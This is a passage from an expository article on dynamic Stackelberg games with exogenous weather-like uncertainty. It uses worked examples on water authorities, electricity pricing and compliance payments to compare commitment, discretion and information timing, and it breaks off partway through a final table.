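# Dynamic Stackelberg games with exogenous information revealed over time

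## The basic model: a leader, a follower and the weather

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a course of action before play begins, and another player, the follower, observes the commitment and responds. A dynamic Stackelberg game is played over several periods. In many applications, payoffs also depend on a random quantity that changes over those periods and that neither player can influence, such as rainfall, temperature or wind. Game theorists treat this quantity as a state of nature. The follower often sees the day's weather before acting that day, while the leader may have had to commit months earlier.

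Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower model in 1934 to describe markets in which some firms dominate others. Basar and Olsder (1980) credit Chen and Cruz (1972) and Simaan and Cruz (1973) with bringing it into control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time. Games with randomness followed within a few years. *Stackelberg Strategies in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Bagchi and Basar, 1981) identifies the first stochastic result as the solution of a discrete-time game with linear dynamics, quadratic payoffs and Gaussian noise. *A Linear Quadratic Partially Observed Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game with Applications* (2020) attributes an early solution of this kind to Castanon and Athans.

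### One round, no weather

Suppose the leader chooses an action $a$ and the follower then chooses an action $b$. The leader's payoff is $L(a,b)$ and the follower's is $F(a,b)$. For each $a$, the follower's best responses are the actions that maximise the follower's own payoff:

$$R(a)=\arg\max_{b}F(a,b).$$

The leader works out $R(a)$ for every $a$ and picks the $a$ that does best once the follower has responded. To do this, the leader must know $F$. Cruz (1975) points out in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* that the follower does not need to know the leader's payoffs, because it needs only the leader's announced strategy to choose a best response.

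Committing first tends to benefit the leader. In a Nash equilibrium, by comparison, neither player commits first and each player's action is a best response to the other's. A leader can always commit to its action from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium action is then still a best response. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that in finite games where the players may randomise, the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those from Nash equilibria of the same game.

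The words "taken as a set" are there because of ties. If $R(a)$ contains several actions, the follower is indifferent between them, but the leader may not be. Suppose a dam authority posts a charge for a unit of water that is worth exactly 5 to a farmer. At a charge of 5 the farmer gains nothing by buying and loses nothing by refusing. If the farmer buys, the authority should charge 5. If the farmer refuses, a charge of 5 earns nothing, 4.99 earns 4.99, 4.999 earns a little more, and no best charge exists. Theorists therefore have to state a convention, and *Leadership in singleton congestion games* distinguishes versions of the equilibrium by whether followers break ties in favour of the leader or against. Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg equilibria for discrete-time dynamic games*, take the cautious side and have the leader maximise the worst payoff over the follower's best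 responses:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{b\in R(a)}L(a,b).$$

The cautious convention matters most to a leader who wants a guarantee. A leader who can make the offer slightly better for the follower loses almost nothing under it, as with the water charge. Much of the dynamic literature assumes that the follower's best response is unique.

### Several periods and a state of nature

Now let the game run for periods $t=1,\dots,T$. The weather in period $t$ is $w_t$. It follows its own probability law, which both players know: the chance of rain tomorrow may depend on whether it rained today, but not on anything the players do. A second quantity, $x_t$, records whatever the players' own actions carry forward, such as the water left in the reservoir. It moves according to

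$$x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,a_t,b_t,w_t).$$

A companion paper on stochastic games by Staňková and De Schutter, also from 2011, likewise adds "nature" as a player that acts at random, according to a probability distribution known in advance.

Each period runs in the same order:

1. The leader's action $a_t$ takes effect, or a rule announced earlier applies.
2. The weather $w_t$ occurs. If the rule depends on today's weather, this settles $a_t$.
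3. The follower sees $w_t$ and chooses $b_t$.
4. The players collect their payoffs $L_t(x_t,a_t,b_t,w_t)$ and $F_t(x_t,a_t,b_t,w_t)$, and the stock moves to $x_{t+1}$.

Before period 1 the leader announces a commitment $\sigma$, which fixes what the leader will do in the circumstances it covers. The follower answers with a strategy $\beta$, a full plan of what to do after each possible run of weather. The leader's problem is

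$$\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t,a_t,b_t,w_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\max_{\beta'}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t(x_t,a_t,b_t,w_t)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ generates the $a_t$ in both sums and the follower's strategy generates the $b_t$. Recent work keeps this form. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) defines the dynamic game by the same order of announcement and response, with costs to minimise in place of payoffs to maximise. The symbol that does most of the work is $\Sigma$, the set of commitments open to the leader.

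Once the leader has committed, there is no contest left for a single follower, only a decision problem under uncertainty. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) puts this formally for one leader and several followers: fixing the leader's policy produces a smaller game among the followers, in which the leader's actions have become part of the environment. For one follower facing actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ set in advance, the problem yields to dynamic programming, that is, to working backwards from the last period. Let $V_t$ be the most the follower can still expect to earn from period $t$ on, having seen today's weather:

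$$V_t(x_t,w_1,\dots,w_t)=\max_{b}\Big\{F_t(x_t,a_t,b,w_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1},w_1,\dots,w_{t+1})\,\big|\,w_1,\dots,w_t\big]\Big\},$$

with $V_{T+1}=0$. The leader solves this for every candidate plan and picks the plan with the best result.

Without random weather, a follower can calculate at the start how $x_t$ will move under the leader's plan, so watching it move adds nothing. Staňková and De Schutter note that the leader's best plan is then the same whether or not the follower can watch. With randomness, this no longer holds, because a follower who sees each disturbance arrive adapts to it, and the leader faces a different pattern of responses. Staňková and De Schutter conclude that the leader has to solve the game against an informed follower separately and cannot reuse the solution of the game in which neither player can watch $x_t$.

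### Who knows what, and when

The information structure of a game specifies what each player knows when making each decision. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) describes games without a clock, by what each decision may depend on. In its version of the one-shot Stackelberg game, the leader's decision may depend only on nature, and the follower's may depend on nature and the leader's decision. The leader must therefore move first, since the follower cannot know a decision that has not yet been made.

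A small example shows how much this list matters. The dam authority leads and the farmer follows. In period 1 the weather is wet or dry with equal probability, and the farmer decides whether to save water. Saved water is worth 4 to the authority. Saving costs the farmer 1 in wet weather and 4 in dry weather. In period 2 the authority decides whether to release water from the dam, and it may not randomize. A release is always worth 3 to the farmer. To the authority it is worth 2 after a dry period and −2 after a wet one, when it adds to the risk of flooding. The authority commits before period 1. All these figures are the same in every row of the table.

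| What the release can depend on | What the farmer knows when deciding to save | Authority's best commitment | Authority's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The weather | Always release, or never | 0 |
| The weather | The weather | Release only after dry weather | 1 |
| The weather and the farmer's saving | The weather | After dry weather, release; after wet weather, release only if the farmer saved | 2 |
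| The weather and the farmer's saving | Only the odds | Release only if the farmer saved | 4 |

When the release cannot depend on the farmer's conduct, the farmer has no reason to save, and the authority can at best match the release to the weather. Once the authority can read the farmer's meter, it can reward saving with a release. This works in wet weather, when a release adds 3 to the farmer's payoff and saving subtracts only 1. It doesn't work in dry weather, when saving subtracts 4, and the authority does better to release anyway. But if the farmer has to decide before knowing the weather, saving subtracts 2.5 on average, so the promise of a release is enough to make the farmer save every time. The authority then earns 6 after dry weather and 2 after wet.

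So the farmer's advance knowledge of the weather halves the authority's payoff in this example, but the effect would differ with other numbers.

### Four things a leader can do

The rows of the table already contain three kinds of commitment.

A *fixed plan* sets every action in advance, regardless of what is observed later. A *weather-contingent rule* lets the leader's action depend on the weather but not on the follower's past actions. Under an *incentive rule*, the leader's action depends on the follower's past actions, and also on the weather when the leader sees it. *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984) uses "incentive strategy" in this sense, for a scheme of rewards or punishments that may work with a delay or on partial information. One of its examples is a utility that uses its prices to steer consumption.

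A fixed plan is a weather-contingent rule that does not vary with the weather, and a weather-contingent rule is an incentive rule that does not depend on the follower. So if the follower's information is held fixed, a wider choice of commitments never lowers the leader's best payoff. Against a farmer who sees the weather, the authority gets 0 with a fixed plan, 1 with a weather-contingent rule and 2 with an incentive rule.

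The alternative to all of these is *discretion*, where the leader makes no promise across periods and chooses afresh in each one. The leader still moves first within the period. In Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), the leader knows the current state and the time, and the follower knows both of these and the action the leader has just taken. To solve such a game, one solves a one-shot Stackelberg game for every possible state in the last period, then works backwards. In the dam example, an authority with discretion would release after dry weather and hold back after wet, whatever the farmer had done. The farmer foresees this and never saves, and the authority earns 1. Basar and colleagues recall an example by Simaan and Cruz in which leading one period at a time need not leave the leader better off.

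The authority earns more under commitment than under discretion only because commitment binds it to releases that it would rather not make after wet weather, once the farmer has saved. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

Control theorists have their own names for these arrangements.

| Leader's behaviour | What $a_t$ may depend on | Usual label in control theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Nothing observed after the start | Open-loop |
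| Weather-contingent rule | The weather so far | Often also open-loop, or "adapted open-loop" |
| Incentive rule | The follower's past actions, and the weather if the leader sees it | Closed-loop, incentive or inverse Stackelberg strategy |
| Discretion | The current state, with a fresh choice each period | Feedback Stackelberg solution |

Papers use the same labels for different kinds of strategy, so a reader who relies on the labels will eventually compare two different games. "Open-loop" is the worst case. For Zheng and colleagues, an open-loop strategy uses only what the player knew at the outset, which makes it a fixed plan. But in *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi, 2012), the "open-loop" leader knows the entire path of the random noise up to the present. If the noise is the weather, that leader can respond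 to the weather so far, and a theorem about such a strategy has little bearing on a leader who must publish next year's charges today.

"Closed-loop" normally means that the leader sees the history of $x_t$, but Bensoussan and colleagues let the leader use only the starting and current values, because the follower's response to a rule with full memory is generally too hard to work out. "Feedback" can describe either a player who sees only the current state or a solution in which the leader leads for one period at a time, which is discretion. In 1975 Cruz complained that people in other fields used "closed-loop" and "feedback" interchangeably, and proposed calling the feedback solution the "Stackelberg equilibrium strategy", but "Stackelberg equilibrium" now covers solutions of every kind. It is safer to check what the author puts in the leader's information set than to rely on the label.

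### States the players move, and states they do not

The word "state" causes part of the confusion. Control theorists mostly use it for $x_t$, which is endogenous because the players' actions change it, whereas the weather is exogenous. A rule that depends on rainfall cannot reward or punish the farmer's actions, because the farmer cannot make it rain. But pumping lowers the reservoir, so a rule that depends on the reservoir's level can reward or punish the farmer even if the leader never sees the pumping.

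How clear that trace is depends on whether the leader can also see the noise. *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues, 2024) works through one game under five information structures. Leader and follower each put effort into a common output, which also moves up and down at random. Both want the final output to be high, and each bears a cost that rises with the square of their own effort. Here, both cost coefficients and the length of the game are set to 1, output starts at zero, and the follower's effort is capped at 2. If the leader's effort can depend on the noise but not on the output, each player exerts an effort of 1 and expects a payoff of 1.5, the same result as under discretion.

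If the leader sees the histories of both the output and the noise, the leader can work out the follower's effort by subtracting the noise and their own contribution from the output. The leader can then threaten to withdraw, or even to work against the output, if the follower slacks, so the follower exerts the full effort of 2. The leader's payoff rises to 2.5, which is the team optimum, the best the leader could do if the follower cooperated fully. The follower's payoff falls to 1. A leader who sees the output but not the noise gets a payoff somewhere in between, which Hernández and colleagues had to compute numerically. They warn that the ranking may not hold in other games.

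They also doubt that anyone observes the noise in practice, since in most models it is a mathematical convenience with no physical counterpart. That doubt is weaker for weather, because rain gauge and thermometer readings are public. A leader with a meter and a weather station can infer a good deal about what the follower did. But the follower's other circumstances, such as an illness or a broken pump, remain part of the noise, so the leader can rarely separate the follower's actions from it exactly.

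Weather that everyone sees differs from a follower's private characteristics, such as how much a particular farmer minds saving water. The two look alike mathematically, since nature picks both and neither player can alter them, but Heymann and colleagues separate them by who can observe them. Under "hidden type", the follower knows the draw and the leader does not, though the leader may see the follower's action. Under "hidden action", the leader cannot see the follower's action. A leader can write public weather into a rule and check afterwards that the follower kept the rule. But the leader can only infer a private characteristic from what the follower does or says, which gives the follower a reason to mislead. Some weather is private too, such as hail on a single field that only the field's owner knows about.

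## One period: whether the weather is known before or after each player moves

In a one-period game, the follower always moves after the leader, but the weather can become known before both moves, between them, or after both, and this timing matters a lot.

Optimisation researchers call a decision *here-and-now* if the player makes it before learning the random quantity, and *wait-and-see* if the player makes it afterwards. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Survey on Bilevel Optimization Under Uncertainty*, apply these terms to bilevel problems, in which the follower's optimisation problem is nested inside the leader's.

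| Order of moves | Leader decides | Follower decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, weather, follower | Here-and-now | Wait-and-see | A supplier prints a tariff in January, and a household decides on a hot day in July how much to run the air conditioning |
| Weather, leader, follower | Wait-and-see | Wait-and-see | The supplier sets the price on the day, and the household responds |
| Leader, follower, weather | Here-and-now | Here-and-now | The supplier prints a tariff, and a factory books a fixed amount of power for the summer |

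If both players see the weather before they move, they play a separate game without uncertainty for each kind of weather. A leader who instead announces in advance a rule that depends on the weather can reach the same result against a follower who sees the weather before moving, because the rule can include the action the leader would have chosen after seeing each kind of weather.

These orders describe what each player can act on, which may differ from the order of events in time. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) sets up an electricity game without an explicit timeline, following Heymann and colleagues. The leader knows only its own private characteristics, while the follower knows its own, the leader's action and the exogenous part of nature, which gives the order leader, weather, follower. A leader may also know the weather and still count as moving before it,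 if it cannot act on that knowledge in time. In one interpretation that Weitzman (2018) gives of a pollution model in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, the regulator and firms learn the firms' costs at the same time, but the regulator cannot change its policy until later.

In practice, a player may make some decisions before the random quantity is revealed and others after it. *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (Burtscheidt and Claus, 2019) describes two-stage problems in which both players do this.

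### The leader's problem when only the follower can wait

Suppose the leader commits to $a$, the weather $w$ occurs, and the follower then chooses. The leader solves

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[L(a,b(w),w)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(w)\in\arg\max_{b}F(a,b,w)\ \text{ for every } w.$$

The leader chooses one action for all weather, while the follower chooses a response $b(w)$ for each kind of weather $w$. *Solving stochastic mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints* (Lin, Chen and Fukushima, 2007) calls this the *lower-level wait-and-see model*, where the lower level is the follower's problem. The paper states the model as a minimisation problem and replaces the follower's maximisation with a variational inequality, a more general condition that can also describe several followers in equilibrium.

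If the weather takes only a few forms, the expectation is a weighted sum. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) studies a packing problem of this kind. The leader picks items before knowing their value, and the follower then packs items from a separate set, within a capacity that depends on the leader's choice. The leader's expected profit is $\sum_s p_s(d_1^s\cdot x+d_2^s\cdot z_s)$, where $p_s$ is the probability of scenario $s$, and $d_1^s$ and $d_2^s$ are the profits per item in that scenario. A scenario subscript on a player's choice shows that the player learns the scenario before choosing. Here only the follower's choice $z_s$ has one, since the leader must commit to the same $x$ for every scenario.

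Burtscheidt and Claus point out that when the leader and follower have the same objective, the problem becomes an ordinary two-stage stochastic programme, in which what is in effect one decision-maker acts, sees what happens and acts again.

The older literature on stochastic programming uses "wait-and-see" for problems in which every decision can wait until the weather is known. As Lin and colleagues note, that version isn't an optimisation problem, since one can only solve each case separately. The lower-level version is an optimisation problem, because someone still has to choose $a$ before knowing the weather.

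"Here-and-now" needs more care when it describes the follower. The natural reading is a follower who maximises an average,

$$b\in\arg\max_{b'}\mathbb{E}_w\big[F(a,b',w)\big],$$

and the examples below use it until the discussion of worst cases. But in the here-and-now model of Lin and colleagues, the follower's single choice has to satisfy the equilibrium condition in almost every state, with the help of a correction after the event that adds to the leader's cost. In robust optimisation, a here-and-now follower guards against the worst case. These are different people, and a leader should expect different behaviour from each.

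### A price posted before a hot day

A customer's demand for electricity depends on the temperature. The number $\theta$ measures how much the customer wants power, and it is 8 on a cool day and 12 on a hot one, with equal probability. Buying $q$ units at price $p$ gives the customer

$$\theta q-\tfrac12 q^2-pq.$$

A customer who knows $\theta$ buys until the next unit is worth its price, so $q=\theta-p$. The supplier earns $pq-\tfrac12q^2$, where $\tfrac12q^2$ is the cost of generation. This cost rises faster than output because the supplier has to use more expensive plants as output grows.

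Start with a fixed price and an informed customer. Substituting $q=\theta-p$ and averaging over the two kinds of day gives the supplier

$$20p-\tfrac32p^2-52,$$

which peaks at $p=6.67$ and is worth 14.67. If the customer instead has to order before knowing the weather, the order is $10-p$ and the supplier expects $20p-\tfrac32p^2-50$. The best price is the same, but the profit is now 16.67.

Finally, suppose the price can depend on the weather. On a day of type $\theta$ the best price is $2\theta/3$, so the supplier charges 5.33 when it is cool and 8 when it is hot. Its expected payoff is 17.33.

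| Arrangement | Price, cool / hot | Units bought, cool / hot | Supplier's expected profit | Customer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, informed customer | 6.67 / 6.67 | 1.33 / 5.33 | 14.67 | 7.56 |
| Fixed price, customer orders blind | 6.67 / 6.67 | 3.33 / 3.33 | 16.67 | 5.56 |
| Weather-contingent price, informed customer | 5.33 / 8 | 2.67 / 4 | 17.33 | 5.78 |

At the same price, the supplier earns 2 less on average when the customer knows the weather. Average sales are 3.33 units and average revenue is 22.22 either way, but generation costs more when sales vary. An informed customer buys 5.33 units on the hot day and 1.33 on the other, which costs the supplier 7.56 on average, whereas generating 3.33 units on both days costs 5.56. The last few units on the hot day are expensive to generate, and the fixed price doesn't reflect that.

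A weather-contingent price sends that signal. It shrinks the gap between hot-day and cool-day sales from 4 units to 1.33 and earns the supplier 2.67 more than the fixed price. In this example, the supplier gains from varying the price only because the customer can react to the weather. If the customer had to order before knowing either the weather or the day's price, the quantity would no longer vary, so both players would care only about the average price and a contingent price would earn the supplier nothing extra.

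### When the customer's knowledge helps

The supplier's loss of 2 under the fixed price is exactly the customer's gain, so their total is unchanged. That is a coincidence of the cost curve. Suppose a public utility wants to maximise the total surplus, which is the value of power to the customer minus the cost of generating it, and let the cost be $cq^2/2$. At a fixed price, an informed customer changes the expected surplus by

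$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-c)}{2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\theta$, here 4.

The formula has three parts. The customer shifts purchases towards days when power is worth more, which adds $\sigma^2$. The customer's own benefit from extra units diminishes, so uneven consumption subtracts $\sigma^2/2$. Uneven generation subtracts a further $c\sigma^2/2$. If $c=0.5$, the customer's knowledge is worth 1 to the two parties together. At $c=1$ it is worth nothing, and at $c=2$ it leaves them 2 units worse off. A utility should want its customers to know the weather before they buy if it has plenty of spare capacity, but not if it is close to its limit, unless it can vary the price.

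This is an old result in other clothes. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a planner should control a producer by setting a price or by ordering a quantity. The producer's costs contain a shock that the planner doesn't know when choosing. Given a price, the producer eventually finds the output that maximises profit under the actual costs. Given an order, the producer makes what the planner asked for. With $B$ for the benefit of output to society and $C$ for its cost, both approximately quadratic, the advantage of the price is

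$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2B''}{2(C'')^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of marginal cost, and $B''$ (negative) and $C''$ (positive) measure how sharply the benefit and cost curves bend. Prices are better than quantities when the cost curve bends more sharply than the benefit curve, and worse when it bends less sharply.

The follower sees the shock in both models. Weitzman's follower is a producer with uncertain costs, whereas the electricity customer has an uncertain benefit, but the algebra is the same. Setting $C''=1$ and $B''=-c$ turns his formula into $\sigma^2(1-c)/2$. An order for a fixed quantity corresponds to the uninformed customer, because in both cases the quantity cannot respond to the shock. In his 2018 paper, Weitzman himself writes that the regulator "acts like a Stackelberg leader".

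In an example from Weitzman's 1974 paper, the benefit of cleaner air depends partly on the weather, so the shock affects the planner's objective and the producer has no reason to react to it. Such a shock does equal harm under both instruments and drops out of $\Delta$, provided that it is independent of the producer's costs.

The answer changes if the two shocks are correlated. In the electricity example, suppose that hot weather raises the cost of each unit generated by 1 and cool weather lowers it by 1. The covariance between demand and this cost is 2, which Weitzman's correction subtracts from the value of the customer's knowledge. With $c=0.5$, that value falls from 1 to −1, because the customer buys more on the days when power costs more to generate.

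The number of followers matters too, though less for weather than for most things. For $n$ similar producers whose cost shocks have correlation $\rho$, Weitzman derived a formula that becomes, in the notation of the electricity example,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[1-c\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)\Big].$$

With $c=2$ and a hundred customers, whose demands are scaled to keep the average total the same, letting the customers respond is worth 1.96 if their shocks are unrelated, because the shocks mostly cancel out. If one heat wave hits them all, $\rho$ is 1 and the value is −2, the same as for a single customer, because having many customers does little to smooth demand when they share the same weather.

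Weitzman says the ideal would be a schedule contingent on the shocks, rather than a fixed price or a fixed quantity. He sets it aside as infeasible because such schedules are complicated, the shocks are hard to quantify, and often only the producer knows them. These are good objections to a schedule based on a factory's private costs, but they are much weaker for one based on the temperature at an official weather station.

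### Paying for a yes or a no

Some leaders want a specific act from the follower. For example, a water authority may want a farmer to leave a field unplanted. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and compliance costs the follower 1 in good weather and 3 in bad weather. The leader gains $b$ from compliance and posts a payment for it in advance. The payment cannot exceed 2.5 or depend on the weather.

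A follower who has to decide before knowing the weather expects a cost of 2, so a payment of 2 is enough and the leader earns $b-2$. An informed follower accepts a payment of 1 in good weather but needs 3 in bad weather, which is more than the leader can pay. The leader's best option is then to offer 1, which the follower accepts half the time, for an expected payoff of $(b-1)/2$.

The leader prefers the uninformed follower when

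$$b-2>\frac{b-1}{2},$$

that is, when $b$ exceeds 3. At $b=5$, the uninformed follower is worth 3 to the leader and the informed one 2. At $b=2$, the comparison reverses, with 0 from the uninformed follower and 0.5 from the informed one. When compliance is worth little, the leader would rather not pay for it in bad weather, and an informed follower does the sorting.

The leader has to satisfy an uninformed follower on average, but an informed follower in every state in which the leader wants compliance. At a payment of 2, the uninformed follower loses 1 in bad weather and makes it back in good weather. A follower who can see bad weather coming has no reason to accept that loss. The farmer in the dam example behaved the same way.

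This works only if the follower's early decision is binding. If the farmer can agree in March and plant the field anyway in May, the farmer is an informed follower regardless of when the contract was signed.

The cap on the payment causes part of the leader's loss when the follower is informed. Without the cap, the leader could pay an informed follower 3 in all weather and earn $b-3$, which is still 1 less than from an uninformed follower. If the payment could also depend on the weather, the leader could offer 1 or 3 accordingly, paying 2 on average, and would lose nothing from the follower's knowledge.

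Sobel (1993), in *Information Control in the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared agents who decide before learning the state of nature with agents who decide after. With two possible outcomes, the principal (the leader, in this setting) typically prefers the informed agent, but this result fails with more than two. The compliance example is an exception with only two outcomes, since the leader prefers an uninformed agent once $b$ is above 3. I would not expect a simple rule about which agent the leader prefers to hold across much variation in what the leader can pay and what the payment can depend on.

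A leader can sometimes choose how much the follower knows. *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination* (Lewis and Sappington, 1994) studies a seller who decides how well buyers can learn their own tastes. When buyers are better informed, the seller can charge more to those who value the product highly, but buyers keep some of the gain. In a variety of settings, the seller does best by giving buyers either the best available information or none.

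Followers can also inform themselves. Iossa and Martimort (2013), in *Hidden Action or Hidden Information?*, argue that whether an agent acts before or after learning about a shock is largely the agent's own choice, because the agent can make an effort to find out. In the compliance example, an uninformed follower breaks even at a payment of 2. With a reliable forecast, the follower would comply only in good weather and earn 0.5 on average, so any forecast that costs less than 0.5 is worth buying. If it costs 0.25, the leader has to raise the payment to 2.5 before the follower no longer gains by buying it. Cheap forecasts therefore reduce the leader's advantage from facing an uninformed follower, even if the leader never publishes a forecast.

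### Leaders who choose quantities

In the examples so far, the leader sets a price or a payment. DeMiguel and Xu (2009), in *A Stochastic Multiple-Leader Stackelberg Model*, studied firms that sell the same product and choose how much to supply. Several leaders choose first, knowing only the probability distribution of demand. Several followers then see the leaders' supply and the actual demand, and choose their own supply. Each leader has to anticipate how the followers will react at every possible level of demand, while competing with the other leaders.

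In a version with one leader, one follower and no production costs, the price is $\theta-x-y$, where $\theta$ is again 8 or 12. The leader chooses its supply $x$ before $\theta$ is known, and the follower chooses its supply $y$ after. The follower's best response is $y=(\theta-x)/2$, so the leader's expected profit is $x(10-x)/2$. The leader therefore supplies 5 and has an expected profit of 12.5. The follower supplies 1.5 when $\theta$ is 8 and 3.5 when $\theta$ is 12, and its expected profit before learning $\theta$ is 7.25.

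If the follower had to choose before seeing demand, it would supply 2.5 and expect a profit of 6.25, but the leader would still expect 12.5. The leader sells a fixed amount, so its expected profit depends only on the average price, which is the same whether or not the follower sees demand. In the tariff example, by contrast, the leader had to produce whatever the follower ordered. If the leader could also see demand before choosing, it would supply 4 or 6, depending on demand, and expect a profit of 13, while the follower's expected profit would fall from 7.25 to 6.5.

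This result depends on the follower staying in the market. If $\theta$ is 6 or 14 and the price cannot fall below zero, the leader's profit has one peak at a supply of 5, worth 12.5, and another at 7, worth 12.25, where the leader earns nothing if demand is low. With several leaders, each leader's best supply could jump between such peaks, which could leave no equilibrium. DeMiguel and Xu proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an equilibrium exists and is unique. They also showed how to approximate it from a sample of possible demands, and applied the model to competition in telecommunications.

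### Planning for the worst weather

A leader who has no reliable probabilities, or cannot afford a bad year, may prefer a guarantee. Robust bilevel optimisation keeps the order leader, weather, follower and replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\max_a\ \min_{w\in W}\ L(a,b(w),w),\qquad b(w)\in\arg\max_bF(a,b,w),$$

where $W$ is the set of weather that the leader wants to guard against. Burtscheidt and Claus treat this as one choice on a menu of attitudes to risk, with the expected value as another. The two can lead to the same decision, as they do in one of Burtscheidt and Claus's own examples.

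Maximizing expected profit and planning for the worst lead to different prices in the electricity example. At 6.67, the price that maximizes expected profit, the supplier earns 21.33 on a hot day but only 8 on a cool one. A supplier who plans for the worst charges 5.33, which guarantees 10.67 but lowers the expected profit from 14.67 to 12. A customer who must order before knowing the weather, and who also plans for the worst, orders as though the day will be cool. The supplier's best guarantee is then still 10.67, so by this measure the customer's knowledge no longer costs the supplier anything.

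It can still make the outcome much worse in other problems. *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2023) gives an example in which the leader chooses $x$, the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 2.5, and the leader wants $x+y$ to be small. The leader must keep $y\le x+1$ and $3x+y\ge3$. An uncertain number determines whether the follower wants $y$ as large or as small as possible.

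If the follower must choose before learning that number, it guards against the worst case by picking $y=0$, and the leader can choose $x=1$ at a cost of 1. If the follower learns the number first, it will sometimes pick $y=2.5$, which would break the leader's constraint at $x=1$. The leader therefore has to raise $x$ to 1.5, for a worst-case cost of 4.

Guarding against every bad outcome at once can be too cautious. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for $\Gamma$-Robust Min-Max Problems* (2026), a here-and-now follower prepares for at most $\Gamma$ of the uncertain values in the objective to turn out badly, as a farmer with twenty fields might prepare for hail on any three of them.

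The leader also has to decide which weather belongs in $W$, and listing the extremes may not be enough. Suppose a farmer has water for one of three crops. In a dry year the crops are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the farmer, and in a wet year 0, 2 and 3, so the farmer plants the first crop in the dry year and the third in the wet year. In a year halfway between, the values are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the farmer plants the second crop, which a leader who had considered only the extremes would not have expected. Buchheim and Henke, whose work Beck and colleagues summarise, showed that adding the cases between those on a list can turn an easily solved problem of this type into a computationally hard one. In ordinary robust optimisation, with a single decision-maker, adding them generally makes no such difference.

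## What the leader gains by committing over several periods

When a game lasts several periods, the follower has to make some decisions before the leader's promises fall due. A household deciding in March whether to buy an air conditioner cares what power will cost in July. By July it owns the air conditioner, and the supplier would like to charge more than it promised. A supplier that can bind itself in March can therefore give the household a July price to rely on, which a leader who moves first only within each period cannot do.

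### How tomorrow's promise affects today's decision

Suppose the leader has announced a weather-contingent rule $\alpha$, so that $a_t=\alpha_t(h_t)$, where $h_t=(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ is the weather up to period $t$. The follower can still work backwards as it would against a fixed plan, with the rule's action in place of one set in advance. The result is the follower's Bellman equation:

$$V_t(x_t,h_t)=\max_b\Big\{F_t\big(x_t,\alpha_t(h_t),b,w_t\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1},h_{t+1})\,\big|\,h_t\big]\Big\}.$$

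The first term contains only what the leader does today. All the leader's later actions sit inside $V_{t+1}$. If the payoffs are smooth and the best $b$ is not at a limit, the follower chooses $b$ so that

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial b}+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial V_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial b}\,\Big|\,h_t\Big]=0.$$

The second term is the value today's action has later because of the stock it leaves behind. The leader's promises influence the follower through this term. If the follower's actions leave nothing behind, the term is zero and the follower ignores the future. A leader who still moves first within each period then gains nothing from promises about later periods.

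Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, formulated a problem of this form in which a firm plans its investment while the government varies a tax credit. The firm's value depends on its own capital, the industry's capital, and exogenous random shocks. The firm needs to know the industry's capital to predict the tax credit, but it is too small to influence either.

### Equipment bought before the weather is known

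The next example has the same structure, with many small, identical customers. In period 1 each buys an amount $k$ of equipment at a cost of $k^2$. In period 2 the weather sets $\theta$, which is 8 when it is cool and 12 when it is hot, with equal probability and so with a variance $\sigma^2$ of 4. Each customer then buys $q$ units of power at price $p$, for a payoff of

$$(\theta+k)q-\tfrac12q^2-pq.$$

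Equipment makes every unit of power more useful. The supplier has no costs, and all the figures below are per customer.

Starting from period 2, a customer buys $q=\theta+k-p$, which is worth $q^2/2$. One more unit of equipment adds 1 to the value of each unit of power, so its worth in period 2 is $q$. In period 1 it costs $2k$. The customer therefore buys equipment until $2k=\mathbb{E}[q]$, which gives

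$$k=10-\mathbb{E}[p].$$

Customers buy equipment according to the average price they expect to pay later.

If the supplier commits to a fixed price, its expected profit is $p(20-2p)$. The best price is 5. Customers then buy 5 units of equipment, and the supplier earns 50. If the supplier instead commits to a price that depends on the weather, it can charge 4 when it is cool and 6 when it is hot, keeping the average price at 5. Customers still buy 5 units of equipment, and the supplier earns 36 in cool weather and 66 in hot weather, or 51 on average.

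Under discretion, the supplier promises nothing and sets the price after seeing both $k$ and $\theta$. Its best price is then $(\theta+k)/2$. Customers know this, so they buy the $k$ that solves $k=10-(10+k)/2$, which gives $k=3.33$.

| Arrangement | Equipment | Price, cool / hot | Power bought, cool / hot | Supplier's expected profit | Customer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 5 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 50 | 27 |
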